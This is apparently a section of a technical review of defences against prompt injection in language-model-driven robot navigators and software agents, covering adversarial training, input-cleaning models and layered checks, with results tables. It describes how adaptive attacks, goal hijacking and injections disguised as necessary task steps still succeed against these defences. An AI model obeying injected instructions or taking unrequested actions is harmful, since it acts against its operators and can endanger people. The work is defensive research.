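Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, started from ordinary pairs of an instruction and some data to apply it to. They inserted an unrelated instruction into the data and gave the model two possible responses, a good one that answers the user and a bad one that obeys the insertion. Earlier defences trained a model only to produce the good response. This leaves the bad one fairly likely, because a language model can produce so many different texts that making one more probable hardly affects another.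 SecAlign trains on both, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ(β log[p(g | x) / p₀(g | x)] − β log[p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)])

In this formula, x is the input with the insertion, and g and b are the good and bad responses. p is the probability the model in training gives a response, and p₀ is the probability the original model gives it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the good response becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

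SecAlign uses a much simpler form of adversarial training. In the full method, an attacker searches for the most damaging input against the current model and repeats the search as the model changes. Chen and colleagues judged this too slow for language models, so they prepared simple insertions in advance.

They tested the trained models with attacks not used in training, including some that they optimised against the defended models with full access to the weights. Before training, the strongest attack succeeded in 89% of cases against the chat model Mistral-7B and 97% against the chat model Llama 3 8B. After training, those rates fell to 1% and 8%. The quality of ordinary answers, as judged by GPT-4, did not fall.

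Those answers came from single requests, but a model trained with SecAlign completed fewer tasks when it had to act. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to the larger Llama 3.3 70B and tested it as an agent. Without any attack, the share of tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2% on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks that require software tools, and from 62.2% to 45.9% on WASP, where a model has to find its way around websites.

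This happened partly because SecAlign had always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model produced nothing. A navigator could easily develop the same fault, since its prompt also mixes several kinds of text in a fixed order.

Meta-SecAlign's two remedies are to place about half of the insertions at the start of the data and to use the original model's own answers as the good and bad responses, so that training changes the model's style as little as possible. The trained 70B model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks and 59.5% of WASP tasks. Its AgentDojo score is higher than the undefended model's because training also fixed some unrelated problems with calling tools. Three other models lost between 1.0 and 2.1 points. The defence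 reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the share of WASP attacks that reached their final aim from 2.4% to zero.

An attacker who adapts to the defence succeeds much more often. With access to the weights, Chen and colleagues still successfully attacked the defended 70B model in 47.1% of cases, down from 98.1% before training. The model had trained only on simple insertions and was vulnerable to anything much more sophisticated.

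### Full adversarial training

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) brought back the search that SecAlign had left out. For each training example, one language model proposes eight hostile insertions, the model being trained responds to them, and a third model scores how fully each response obeys the insertion. The scores guide the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model being trained is trained on the most effective insertion found. The whole process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama 3.1 8B.

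SecPO also changes the loss. The DPO formula keeps the model close to the original, which preserves its abilities. But it does so on inputs that contain an insertion, where the original model often follows the attacker's instructions, so it also preserves some of that weakness. SecPO replaces p₀(g | x) and p₀(b | x) with p₀(g | c) and p₀(b | c), where c is the same input without the insertion. The model then stays close to the original's behavior on clean input. In effect, training concentrates on the examples where the insertion swayed the original model most.

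Chen and colleagues tested each change separately against three adaptive attacks that they had not used in training. Two search for a working injection, making up to 800 attempts per case. The third is a language model trained to break the defence being tested, and it gets 10 attempts. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Adversarial training, DPO loss | Adversarial training, SecPO loss |
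|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | First search | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Second search | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained attacker | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | First search | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Second search | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Trained attacker | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

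Meta-SecAlign, which had nearly stopped fixed attacks, gave very little protection against the learned attacker. For the smaller model, adversarial training helped the most, and the new loss cut the number of attacks that still succeeded by more than half. The larger model had no attacker of its own but trained on the insertions found for the smaller one, and it did about as well. Other developers can therefore reuse the data without repeating the search.

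The models' general abilities hardly changed after this training. The average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for the smaller model and from 88.9% to 89.1% for the larger.

Some of the protection carried over to tasks not seen in training, which matters for using the method on a robot. The training examples were all single requests, but the defence also helped on AgentDojo, where the model takes a series of actions. There the search attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the defended Qwen model and 81.3% against the undefended one. The defence also worked on hostile text written onto images, although the training had used no images. Attackers with up to 1,600 attempts never achieved three goals that they had achieved in 80% to 100% of cases against the undefended model.

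The attacks that still succeeded tended to present the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one collection of agent tasks, the agent still completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks. A navigator fooled in the same way might make an unrequested stop on the way to its destination, which, like a jailbreak, would not show up in its success rate.

Like the game of Lin and colleagues, SecPO trains against the current model, but its attacker only searches and doesn't learn. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) is closer to the original form. It trains an attacker and a tool-using agent together, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average reward. The agent's reward covers usefulness as well as safety, so the agent can't win simply by refusing to act.

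### Training robots that act directly on images and words

Researchers have also applied adversarial training to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Most of this work concerns robot arms.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (*RobustVLA*, 2025) trained two such models to withstand disturbances to their outputs and inputs. For outputs, they computed the small error in the arm's movements that would most increase the model's training loss, and trained the model to cope with it. For inputs, they trained the model to choose the same action when an image or instruction changed but the task did not.

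With many possible disturbances, they had to decide which to train on next. They treated this as a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and at training step n picked the disturbance i with the highest value of

r(i) + α√(log n / n(i))

where r(i) is how much the disturbance raises the model's error, n(i) is how often training has used it so far, and α sets how much to favour neglected ones. The formula keeps returning to whatever hurts the model most but still tries the others now and then.

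They tested the method under 17 kinds of disturbance on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. For the model π0, average success under disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbance fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. The method also helped with disturbances left out of training, such as an external force on the arm, though that gain was small (37.1% to 40.8%). Training on randomly chosen disturbances did not help (61.8% on average), much as random word swaps had not helped Lin and colleagues.

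The results for instructions differ sharply by type:

| Change to the instruction | π0 | Random disturbances | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 78.7% | 78.8% | 91.3% |
| Different sentence structure | 84.7% | 72.3% | 93.9% |
| Ambiguous or distracting prompts | 79.2% | 56.7% | 80.2% |

Only the third type, which Guo and colleagues call "adversarial prompts", resembles an attack. Training improved performance on these prompts by one point, compared with 12.6 and 9.2 points for harmless rewording. Learning to treat two phrasings of a request as equivalent does not necessarily teach a model which parts of its input to ignore.

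On a real robot arm trained with only 25 demonstrations, RobustVLA beat π0 by 65.6 percentage points under disturbance. The spoken instructions in that test included dialects, unusual word order and irrelevant remarks, so they also tested robustness to noise.

Other work defends against attacks on the camera's view rather than on the instruction. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, made printed patches that disrupt a robot's view, then trained the part of the model that processes images to represent a scene similarly with and without the patch. The patches contain no commands, so the defence addresses a different problem from prompt injection.

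Instructions are still a weak point. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to make small, plausible edits to instructions without access to the target's inner workings. Across six current vision-language-action models on LIBERO, the edits cut task success by 20.6%, made action sequences 55% longer and raised constraint violations by 33%.

### The experiment nobody has done

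No one has published an adversarially trained language-model navigator that resists prompt injection. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 61 records of defences for robots and similar systems up to 15 August 2026. They found that most effort had gone into checking actions and monitoring the machine while it runs.

One obstacle is the amount of computation required. SecPO made 240 attempts on each of 19,157 training examples, or about 4.6 million responses. If each attempt were a VELMA route of about 40 decisions, the same search would need about 184 million decisions, plus the accompanying simulation. A developer could avoid most of this computation by attacking single decisions, as Lin and colleagues did, but would miss attacks whose effects build up over a route.

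A second obstacle is how navigators receive text. SecAlign and its successors put untrusted data in a separate, labelled part of the prompt and train the model to ignore instructions there. VELMA's prompt has no such part. A designer could add one for everything from the cameras, which might protect a navigator against hostile signs. It would not stop the attack of Wen and colleagues, because their suffix is inside the operator's instruction, which the model is supposed to obey. It also would not help against a malicious operator, a threat that all three of Chen's papers exclude.

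Building a navigator on a language model that already has this training would take less computation. The results on AgentDojo and on images give some reason for optimism, but in jailbreak tests by Lyu and colleagues, models with safety training for chat still carried out most harmful movement orders. Further training on routes could also weaken the defence, as 200,000 clean iterations might have done in 2021. Liu and colleagues could easily test the approach by building the same navigator on a defended and an undefended model, retuning PINA's hostile text against each, and measuring SPL on clean routes as well.

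## Cleaning instructions with a second language model

A developer who can't retrain a navigator can put a second language model in front of it to delete suspicious text from each instruction and rewrite the rest. In March 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested this defence on three navigators in NavTrust, their benchmark of bad input, and compared it with three ways of coping with faulty cameras and depth sensors. The defence has been tested more thoroughly against hostile text in software agents that read emails and other documents, but removing such text is easier there than in a robot's instructions.

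### Harmless and hostile changes to an instruction

NavTrust corrupts instructions in five ways. Three are not meant to do harm: a language model rewrites the instruction in one of four styles (friendly, novice, professional or formal), a program puts the most meaningful words in capitals, or blanks replace minor words such as articles and some adjectives. The other two are hostile and add a misleading phrase, either before the instruction, leaving its original wording intact, or in the system prompt.

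Two of the three navigators, NaVid and Uni-NaVid, are large models that take in video from an ordinary camera. The third, ETPNav, plans its route over a map built from depth readings and processes instructions with a smaller language model, fine-tuned on a narrow range of styles. Most of the results come from Room-Across-Room (RxR), a dataset with longer and more complex instructions than R2R. The table shows the drop in success rate on RxR, in percentage points.

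| Change to the instruction | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the minor words blanked out | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Friendly or novice style | 13–18 | 24–27 | 26–33 |
| Professional or formal style | 22–26 | 31–36 | 37–40 |

The paper prints these losses as percentages, but they fit its retention scores only if they are percentage points. Capitals changed success rates by at most 2 points. Misleading phrases before the instruction lowered the three navigators' success rates by roughly 10 to 30 points, and combining them with heavy blanking stopped nearly all successful navigation. Jiang and colleagues could attack only NaVid and Uni-NaVid through the system prompt, because ETPNav's design doesn't allow this attack.

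A formal tone harmed ETPNav more than the misleading phrases harmed any navigator. The instruction's language could matter even more. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of runs with instructions in American English, but in only 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. A cleaner could therefore raise scores on this benchmark considerably without stopping any attacks.

The hostile phrases were also fairly weak because they were generic and, unlike the suffixes of Wen and colleagues, not optimised to mislead a model.

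### From free text to a standard instruction

Jiang and colleagues call their cleaner a "safeguard LLM". It runs once, before the robot moves. It removes unsafe text and rewrites the rest in the style of a standard navigation dataset, without changing the meaning. (The paper gives the dataset as RxR in one place and R2R in another.) They made one version by fine-tuning LLaMA 3.2, an open model, and compressing it to 8-bit numbers to save memory. The other version uses OpenAI's o3 with a prompt and no further training.

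Suppose, to take an invented example, that the navigator's owner has typed a good instruction and somebody else has added a harmless sentence at the start:

> Everyone admires the blue carpet upstairs. Kindly proceed beyond the dining table, avail yourself of the second door on the left and come to a halt adjacent to the piano.

A good cleaner would produce something like this:

> Walk past the dining table. Go through the second door on the left and stop next to the piano.

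By deleting the remark about the carpet, the cleaner removed a landmark that isn't on the route, which is a defence against an attacker. It also replaced "avail yourself of" with "go through", which gives the navigator words it was trained on but doesn't defend against an attacker.

The cleaner can fail at either job. If it drops the word "second", the robot enters the wrong room even when there is no attack. If the added sentence had been "Look into the kitchen first", the cleaner could not have determined from the text alone whether the owner wanted that.

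### How much the safeguard recovered

Jiang and colleagues tested the safeguard on R2R and reported how much it raised the performance retention score, the average share of clean performance that a system keeps under corruption.

| Navigator | Gain with fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 | Gain with prompted o3 |
|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Uni-NaVid | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| ETPNav | 0.32 | 0.20 |

According to Jiang and colleagues, o3 was better at rewording changes of style and tone because of its wider vocabulary and knowledge of the world, while the fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 was better at removing hostile text and producing the standard form. These results don't show that LLaMA 3.2 is the better model for the job, because it was fine-tuned for the task and o3 was only prompted.

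ETPNav gained the most from both cleaners. Its language model handles the narrowest range of styles, so we would expect this result if much of the benefit comes from familiar wording.

Experiments with robot arms also suggest that familiar wording helps. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that the model π0.5, tested in simulation, turned on a stove in every run when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate". They then scored more than 5,000 combinations of task and phrasing on a related model, π0, and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules. A second model used these rules to rewrite each new instruction once, before the arm moved. On twelve tasks not used to derive the rules, rewriting raised the success rate from about a quarter of runs by 16% to 27% in relative terms.

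Rewriting without those rules worked less well. On convoluted instructions, it left success almost unchanged, at 24.3% compared with 24.5%. On the benchmark's own wording, it lowered success from 36.1% to 30.5%, though that test had only twelve instructions. A cleaner without rules about which words suit a particular robot may therefore make ordinary trips less successful. Watts and Cui call their convoluted instructions "adversarial", but none contained hostile commands.

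### Three remedies for faulty sensors

The other three mitigations in NavTrust change the navigator itself. Jiang and colleagues tested them on ETPNav, using R2R, and only against faults in camera images and depth readings.

Data augmentation adds damaged images and depth readings to the training data. In teacher-student distillation, a navigator already trained on damaged input guides a second one to make similar choices. Adapters are small trainable parts added to the networks that process images and depth, while the original weights stay fixed. The table gives the retention score for each method.

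| Mitigation | Camera faults | Depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault at each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one fault for the whole run | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with more severe faults | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Teacher-student distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Keeping one fault for a whole run probably worked better because ETPNav could update its map consistently. Distillation gave the best balance. Adapters raised retention under depth faults from 0.62 to 0.89 but did badly with camera faults. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor camera results to an incompatibility with the network that processes images.

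These scores can't be ranked against the safeguard's gains, because one set of tests used degraded camera images, such as those from a dirty lens, and the other used misleading instructions. There is no reason to expect a system that handles degraded images better to also handle misleading instructions better.

The score of 0.72 for depth faults, with one fault per run, is an average of very uneven results. The navigator succeeded in 65% of runs on clean input, 59% with random noise in its depth readings, and only 25% with depth readings missing.

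### How much of the gain concerns attacks

The safeguard's gains are averages too, and they mix harmless changes with hostile ones. Suppose NaVid's average covers eight conditions: four styles, capitals, blanks and the two hostile phrases. If the safeguard raised retention by 0.28 for each of the four styles and did nothing else, the average would rise by

4 × 0.28 / 8 = 0.14

which is the whole gain for NaVid with the fine-tuned LLaMA. Jiang and colleagues' remark that this model was good at removing hostile text suggests that the real gain came partly from the hostile conditions, but the average can't show how much.

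A cleaner that processes only the operator's instruction also can't remove hostile text from the system prompt, which reaches the navigator by another path.

Jiang and colleagues tested the safeguard on a physical robot in their laboratory, using a change of style rather than an attack. Under clean conditions, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav each reached the goal in 25 steps. When the instruction was in a professional style, Uni-NaVid took 55 steps and ETPNav failed. When the safeguard rewrote the instruction, Uni-NaVid took 33 steps and ETPNav reached the goal in 49.

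Rewriting could backfire with jailbreaks in the same way as prompts that improve planning. If the cleaner failed to detect a harmful order, it would pass the order on in the wording the navigator follows best.

### Cleaners that protect software agents

Researchers have tested cleaning much more thoroughly on agents that use software tools. These agents receive a trusted request from the user and untrusted data from other sources, such as emails, and the cleaner processes only the untrusted data.

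*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used an ordinary language model to check whether data contained an injected instruction and, if so, copy it out. A program then deleted the matching text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. On AgentDojo, the set of office tasks, attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defence. The rate fell below 0.5% when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini did the cleaning, and to 6.8% with the older GPT-3.5.

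Very small models were poor cleaners. A version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 63% of clean data. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of the injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind. Needing a larger model could be a problem for a robot that has to run its cleaner on board.

Training can make up for some of the difference in size. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to minimise

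L = −log p(c | u, x)

where u is the user's trusted request, x is the data, with or without an injection, and c is the clean data the model should output. Averaged over three benchmarks, using the most successful attack on each, attacks succeeded in 2.2% of cases with this filter and 5.9% with PromptArmor using GPT-4.1. The filter also did less damage to ordinary work. As in NavTrust, the trained cleaner beat a stronger model that had only a prompt.

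Early versions of DataFilter sometimes deleted an injection and then made up a continuation of the text. A made-up turn in a route instruction could do as much damage as an injected one. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the filter on data that broke off abruptly.

The software agent's case is easier because the filter can use the request u. When Wang and colleagues trained a filter without it, the filter stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it did so by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including useful ones. *CommandSans* (2025) deliberately does something similar, removing all instructions aimed at an AI system from the data that tools return. This cuts attack success on AgentDojo from 34% to 3%.

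A navigator can't use that rule on its main input, because a route instruction is almost entirely commands. If the hostile text is inside the operator's instruction, the cleaner also has no separate, trusted request to compare it with. A developer could supply one, for instance by asking the operator to pick the destination on a map. The cleaner could then look for directions that lead somewhere else.

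### Paraphrasing and attacks on the cleaner

Some defences paraphrase the input without trying to find hostile text. This may disrupt a suffix that depends on its exact wording, but a faithful paraphrase preserves a clear hostile command. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing on five models that operate a computer through typed commands, using tasks on which the agents were especially vulnerable. Paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 41.9%, but attacks on two of the models became slightly more successful.

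An explicit warning in the prompt against following injected instructions worked much better, lowering the rate to 14.3%. This effect is larger than that of the reminder in *PINA* on NavGPT, though the models, tasks and attacks all differ. The warning also made some models perform worse. With Gemma 3 12B, the share of tasks completed fell by 16.9 points.

A cleaner is itself a language model, so an attacker can try to mislead it as well as the navigator. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with an automated search for better attacks, and the attacks succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. Wang and colleagues used a much stronger adaptive attack, in which an advanced language model repeatedly revised the hostile text using information about the defence. This attack succeeded in 93% of cases against PromptArmor and 83% against DataFilter, compared with 100% with no defence.

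Jiang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Their safeguard might resist them better than DataFilter does, because it rewrites the whole instruction, while DataFilter copies out whatever it doesn't delete. But a rewriting model can repeat a hostile request in new words, and it has no trusted request to check the result against.

### Text that appears along the way

Because the safeguard runs before the robot moves, it can't remove hostile text that enters through the camera later, such as the words on a sign. Other cleaners keep working during the task. *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a loop that repeatedly inspects incoming data for instructions that could compromise the agent.

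*CausalArmor* (2026) describes a more selective method, which starts cleaning only when untrusted text appears to be behind an action the agent has proposed. The cleaner receives the user's request and a description of the tool the agent is about to use, which help it decide what to remove. *CausalArmor* also hides the agent's earlier written reasoning, because the agent may already have built the hostile instruction into it.

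A navigator that writes out its plans would need the same treatment, but hiding text can't undo a wrong turn. The text has to be cleaned before the navigator moves, or the navigator needs a way to find its route again.

Frequent cleaning also takes time. The rewriting system of Watts and Cui needed about 12.5 seconds per instruction with Claude, or about 4 seconds with a small model running locally. Repeating this at each of the roughly 40 steps of a VELMA route would add more than eight minutes with Claude and almost three with the local model. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter, running on commercial servers, adds less than 0.6 seconds to a whole AgentDojo task, so a small, specially trained filter is more realistic for a moving robot.

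## Combining prompt, memory and collision checks on a mobile robot

Rewording, retraining and cleaning are all meant to stop hostile text from changing what the language model decides. If they fail, the bad command goes straight to the motors. Wenxiao Zhang and colleagues at the University of Western Australia added a check on the command before it reaches the motors, and combined it with two defences on the model's side. *SafeEmbodAI* (Zhang, Braunl and colleagues, 2024) tested the combination in rooms with different obstacles, and *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of attack. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (September 2025) merged the two papers and added trials on a physical robot.

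### Three layers around GPT-4o

The robot has to find a red can in a simulated room and drive up to it. At each step GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives a camera image, a typed human instruction and a plot of the distances to nearby obstacles. A laser sensor called a LiDAR measures these distances in 360 directions around the robot. GPT-4o replies with commands to move a given number of millimetres, turn by a given angle or stop.

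Hostile text enters through the typed instruction, as it did with VELMA. Unlike VELMA, this robot's model gets its task from the developer's system prompt, so it has something trusted to compare the instruction with.

The first layer is a security prefix in the system prompt. It warns the model that the human instruction may come from an attacker and tells it to put its own task first if the two conflict. (The rewordings that Wen and colleagues tried on VELMA never mentioned an attacker.) The model must also describe each input in its reply and say whether the instruction is an attack. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any step that blocks a command when the model flags an attack, so the flag can inform an operator but doesn't stop the robot.

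The second layer is a record of past commands and their results. Each request to GPT-4o is independent, so without this record the model would have no information about the previous step. In an example from *SafeEmbodAI*, the camera detects the can, but the robot then moves and the can drops out of view. The LiDAR still registers an object there but can't distinguish a can from an obstacle. An attacker's false message that the spot is blocked could then send the robot away, unless the model has a record of the can being there a moment ago.

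With the record, the command at step i is

C(i) = L(I(i) | Y, R(i−1))

where L is the language model, I(i) is the current images and instruction, Y is the system prompt with its prefix, and R(i−1) is the set of commands from the previous step with their results. The database also keeps the robot's position and heading, recently detected obstacles and earlier failures. Since the formula passes on only the latest step, the record should help more against a lie about what has just happened than against one about something ten steps back.

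The third layer is a rule in ordinary code, which allows a move of length d only if

l(θ) − |d| ≥ m for every direction θ between −r and r

Here l(θ) is the LiDAR's distance to the nearest obstacle in direction θ, m is the safety margin, and r sets the width of the sector that the rule checks. Suppose the robot has 900 mm clear in every direction in the sector and the margin is 300 mm. A 500 mm move passes because it would leave 400 mm, but a 700 mm move fails because it would leave only 200 mm. The 500 mm move would also fail if an object in just one of those directions were 750 mm away, since that would leave 250 mm.

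When a move fails, GPT-4o receives the error and tries again. After three failed retries the run ends and counts as a failed mission.

### What each layer can catch

Hostile text can't directly change the result of the collision rule, because the rule uses only the LiDAR readings and the length of the move. The rule can stop an order to ram a wall even if GPT-4o has accepted it. But like any collision check, it will allow a collision-free drive to the wrong place, and Huang and colleagues criticise such filters for not addressing errors of intent.

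The rule also treats turning and stopping as safe in all conditions, so it would not prevent an attacker from making the robot spin on the spot or stand still in a doorway.

Even against collisions, the rule depends on what the sensor can measure. One of the paper's examples of danger is a delivery robot that a false command sends towards a staircase. Many mobile robots have a LiDAR that scans a horizontal plane. At the top of the stairs, it would measure only open air, so the rule would allow the move. The formula also checks the sector around the robot's current heading, but the 2024 version of the robot could reverse. Unless the software turns the sector around for a reverse move, it checks the wrong side.

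Moving obstacles are another weakness. If the software follows the formula, it checks each move against the same scan it sent to GPT-4o, which takes several seconds to reply. A person walking at 1.4 m per second covers almost 10 m in seven seconds. A physical robot would need a separate check that keeps running while it moves.

The prefix and the record can catch errors of intent, but both rely on GPT-4o's judgement. The prefix helps if GPT-4o detects that an instruction conflicts with its task, and the record helps if the instruction contradicts something the robot has just done or observed. An instruction to take a pointless detour through an unexplored room doesn't contradict the record, and it doesn't obviously conflict with the task of searching for a can.

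### Results for open and subtle attacks

The team tested openly harmful commands, such as an order to drive into an obstacle, and goal hijacking, which sounds like ordinary advice but leads the robot away from its target. In each run, these attacks replaced 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the human instructions. The averages in the table give more weight to the heavier attacks.

| Measure | Harmful command, no defence | Harmful command, defence | Hijacking, no defence | Hijacking, defence |
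|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the flag | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Recall of the flag | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Mission score | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Response time | 5.6 s | 6.6 s | 5.6 s | 7.1 s |

Without an attack, the mission score was 0.5 and GPT-4o took 4.7 seconds to respond.

Recall is the share of attacks that the model flagged. Even with the defence, the model missed about seven in ten attacks of each kind. Without the defence, it never flagged a hijacking.

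Precision is the share of flagged instructions that really were attacks, and the high precision figures are less reassuring than they look. Runs in which every instruction is hostile carry 40% of the weight in the average, and in those runs every flag is correct by definition. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. A detector that catches 30% of attacks and has 90% precision when half of all instructions are hostile must wrongly flag about 3.3% of honest instructions. If only 10 instructions in 1,000 were hostile, it would catch three of them and raise 33 false alarms.

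The mission score, which Zhang and colleagues call the Mission Oriented Exploration Rate, gives partial credit for unfinished runs:

Score = (1/N) Σ t(j) · s(j) / S

N is the number of runs, s(j) is the number of steps in run j, and S is the maximum number of steps. A completed run scores 1 whatever its length. The value of t is 0.6 for a run that hits the 100-second limit and 0.3 for one that ends in an accident or after too many rejected commands. A robot that wanders safely until time runs out can therefore score up to 0.6 without finding the can, so an average of 0.50 might mean that half of the runs succeeded or that none did. In three of the four rooms in *SafeEmbodAI*, the undefended robot under attack completed no runs but still scored between 0.12 and 0.25.

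By this measure, the defence recovered 98% of the loss from openly harmful commands but only 27% of the loss from hijacking. GPT-4o flagged both kinds of attack about equally often, so flagging can't explain the difference. It may have ignored many harmful commands without flagging them, because a command to crash plainly conflicts with the task of reaching a can.

The defence also increased the robot's response time from 4.7 to 7.1 seconds, reducing the number of decisions it could make within the 100-second limit from about 21 to 14. A longer limit might not have helped much, because the team found that runs of more than about 25 steps almost never succeeded.

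Even with the defence on, more hostile instructions did more damage. Zhang and colleagues describe the defence as shifting the curves without flattening them. They don't report testing adaptive attacks, in which the hostile text is written to get around the prefix.

### On a physical robot

For the physical trials, the team used a Pioneer wheeled research robot with a camera and a LiDAR. The robot had to reach a yellow recycling bin in a laboratory with foam blocks as obstacles.

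| Attack | Score, no defence | Score, defence | Response, no defence | Response, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | 0.36 | 0.50 | 6.31 s | 6.37 s |
| Goal hijacking | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6.43 s | 6.49 s |

The defence helped in both cases, though by less than in simulation, and it added only about 1% to the response time. The undefended robot did better in the laboratory than in the simulator, perhaps because nothing in the laboratory moved. Without a score for the physical robot under no attack, we can't tell how much of the lost performance the defence restored. The trials used a single layout, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.32 could be due to chance.

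### Where 30.8% and 325% come from

The paper's headline results are improvements of 30.8% in the comparison of the two attacks and 325% across the four simulated rooms. Neither figure is an increase in the share of successful missions, although Huang and colleagues describe the 30.8% that way in their survey.

The 2024 prompt-injection study shows how the smaller figure arose. Zhang and colleagues took the relative change in each measure and averaged the changes in two groups:

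- Detection: (51.9 + 28.1 + 31.4) / 3 = 37.1%, from precision, recall and F1 score.
- Performance: (99.9 − 2.9 − 23.9) / 3 = 24.4%, from the mission score, the use of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and the response time.

The average of 37.1 and 24.4 is 30.8, but this figure has no practical meaning because it weighs a doubled mission score against slower replies at an arbitrary fixed rate. An operator whose robot has time to spare would care only about the 99.9% gain in mission score, and one whose robot works among moving people might care more about the 23.9% slowdown in replies.

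Relative changes also can't be calculated when the starting value is zero, as it was for all three detection measures under hijacking. The published averages would make sense if the team used the absolute gain for hijacking, counting a rise from 0 to 0.32 as 32%, and averaged it with the relative gain for harmful commands. The papers don't explain how the team handled the zeros.

Small starting values cause the opposite problem in the 325% figure. In the room with stationary obstacles, the share of steps at which GPT-4o reported an attack rose from 0.02 to 0.35, a relative gain of 1,650%. In the two rooms with moving obstacles, *SafeEmbodAI* reports starting values of zero. The mission score rose by an average of 154% over the four rooms, and measures for which lower is better, such as distance or tokens, can't improve by more than 100%. Most of the 325% must therefore come from the detection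 rate, mainly because it started so close to zero.

The 267% that *SafeEmbodAI* reports for its hardest room is easier to interpret. There, the mission score under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.44.

### Which layer did the work

Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that their bare baseline lets them isolate the effect of each component, but they report results only with the whole defence on or off.

It is unclear which layers were switched off when the two attacks were compared. The 2025 paper describes the undefended robot as having no prefix, record or collision check. The 2024 study seems to report the same experiment, with the same room, attack rates and 30.8% gain, but it treats the record and collision check as parts of the basic robot and counts only the prefix and the flag as the "defence". The physical trials may also have removed only the prefix and the flag, since the 2025 paper says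 they were run with and without "the secure prompting defence".

If the 2024 description is right, the experiment isolated one layer, and most of the recovery from harmful commands came from a few sentences in the prompt. The collision rule would also have been active when those commands cut the mission score to 0.22. This is possible because the score doesn't distinguish a crash from a run that the rule ended safely after repeated rejections. The number of collisions would show what the rule contributed, but the papers don't report it.

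The tests in *SafeEmbodAI* compare the robot with and without the whole framework, both under attack and on clean runs.

| Room | No framework, clean | No framework, attacked | Framework, clean | Framework, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Stationary obstacles | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Both kinds | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

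The framework raised the score in every room even without an attack. In the room with both kinds of obstacle, it added 0.34 without an attack and 0.32 with one. Most of the 267% gain may therefore reflect better driving in general, which the record and the collision check could provide without recognising any hostile text.

The framework clearly reduced the harm done by the attack only among stationary obstacles, where the loss fell from 0.55 to 0.15. In the empty room and the room with both kinds of obstacle, the attack caused a loss of about 0.2 with or without the framework. Among moving obstacles, the loss was 0.46 with the framework and 0.10 without it, but the undefended robot did so badly there even without an attack that its performance could not fall much further.

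### When layers fail together

The usual argument for layers is arithmetic. If each of two checks misses 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Independence here means that an attack which gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If the failures have a correlation of c, the joint miss rate becomes

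0.1 × 0.1 + c × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09c

The two checks together miss 5.5% of attacks when c is 0.5 and 10% when c is 1, where the second check catches no additional attacks.

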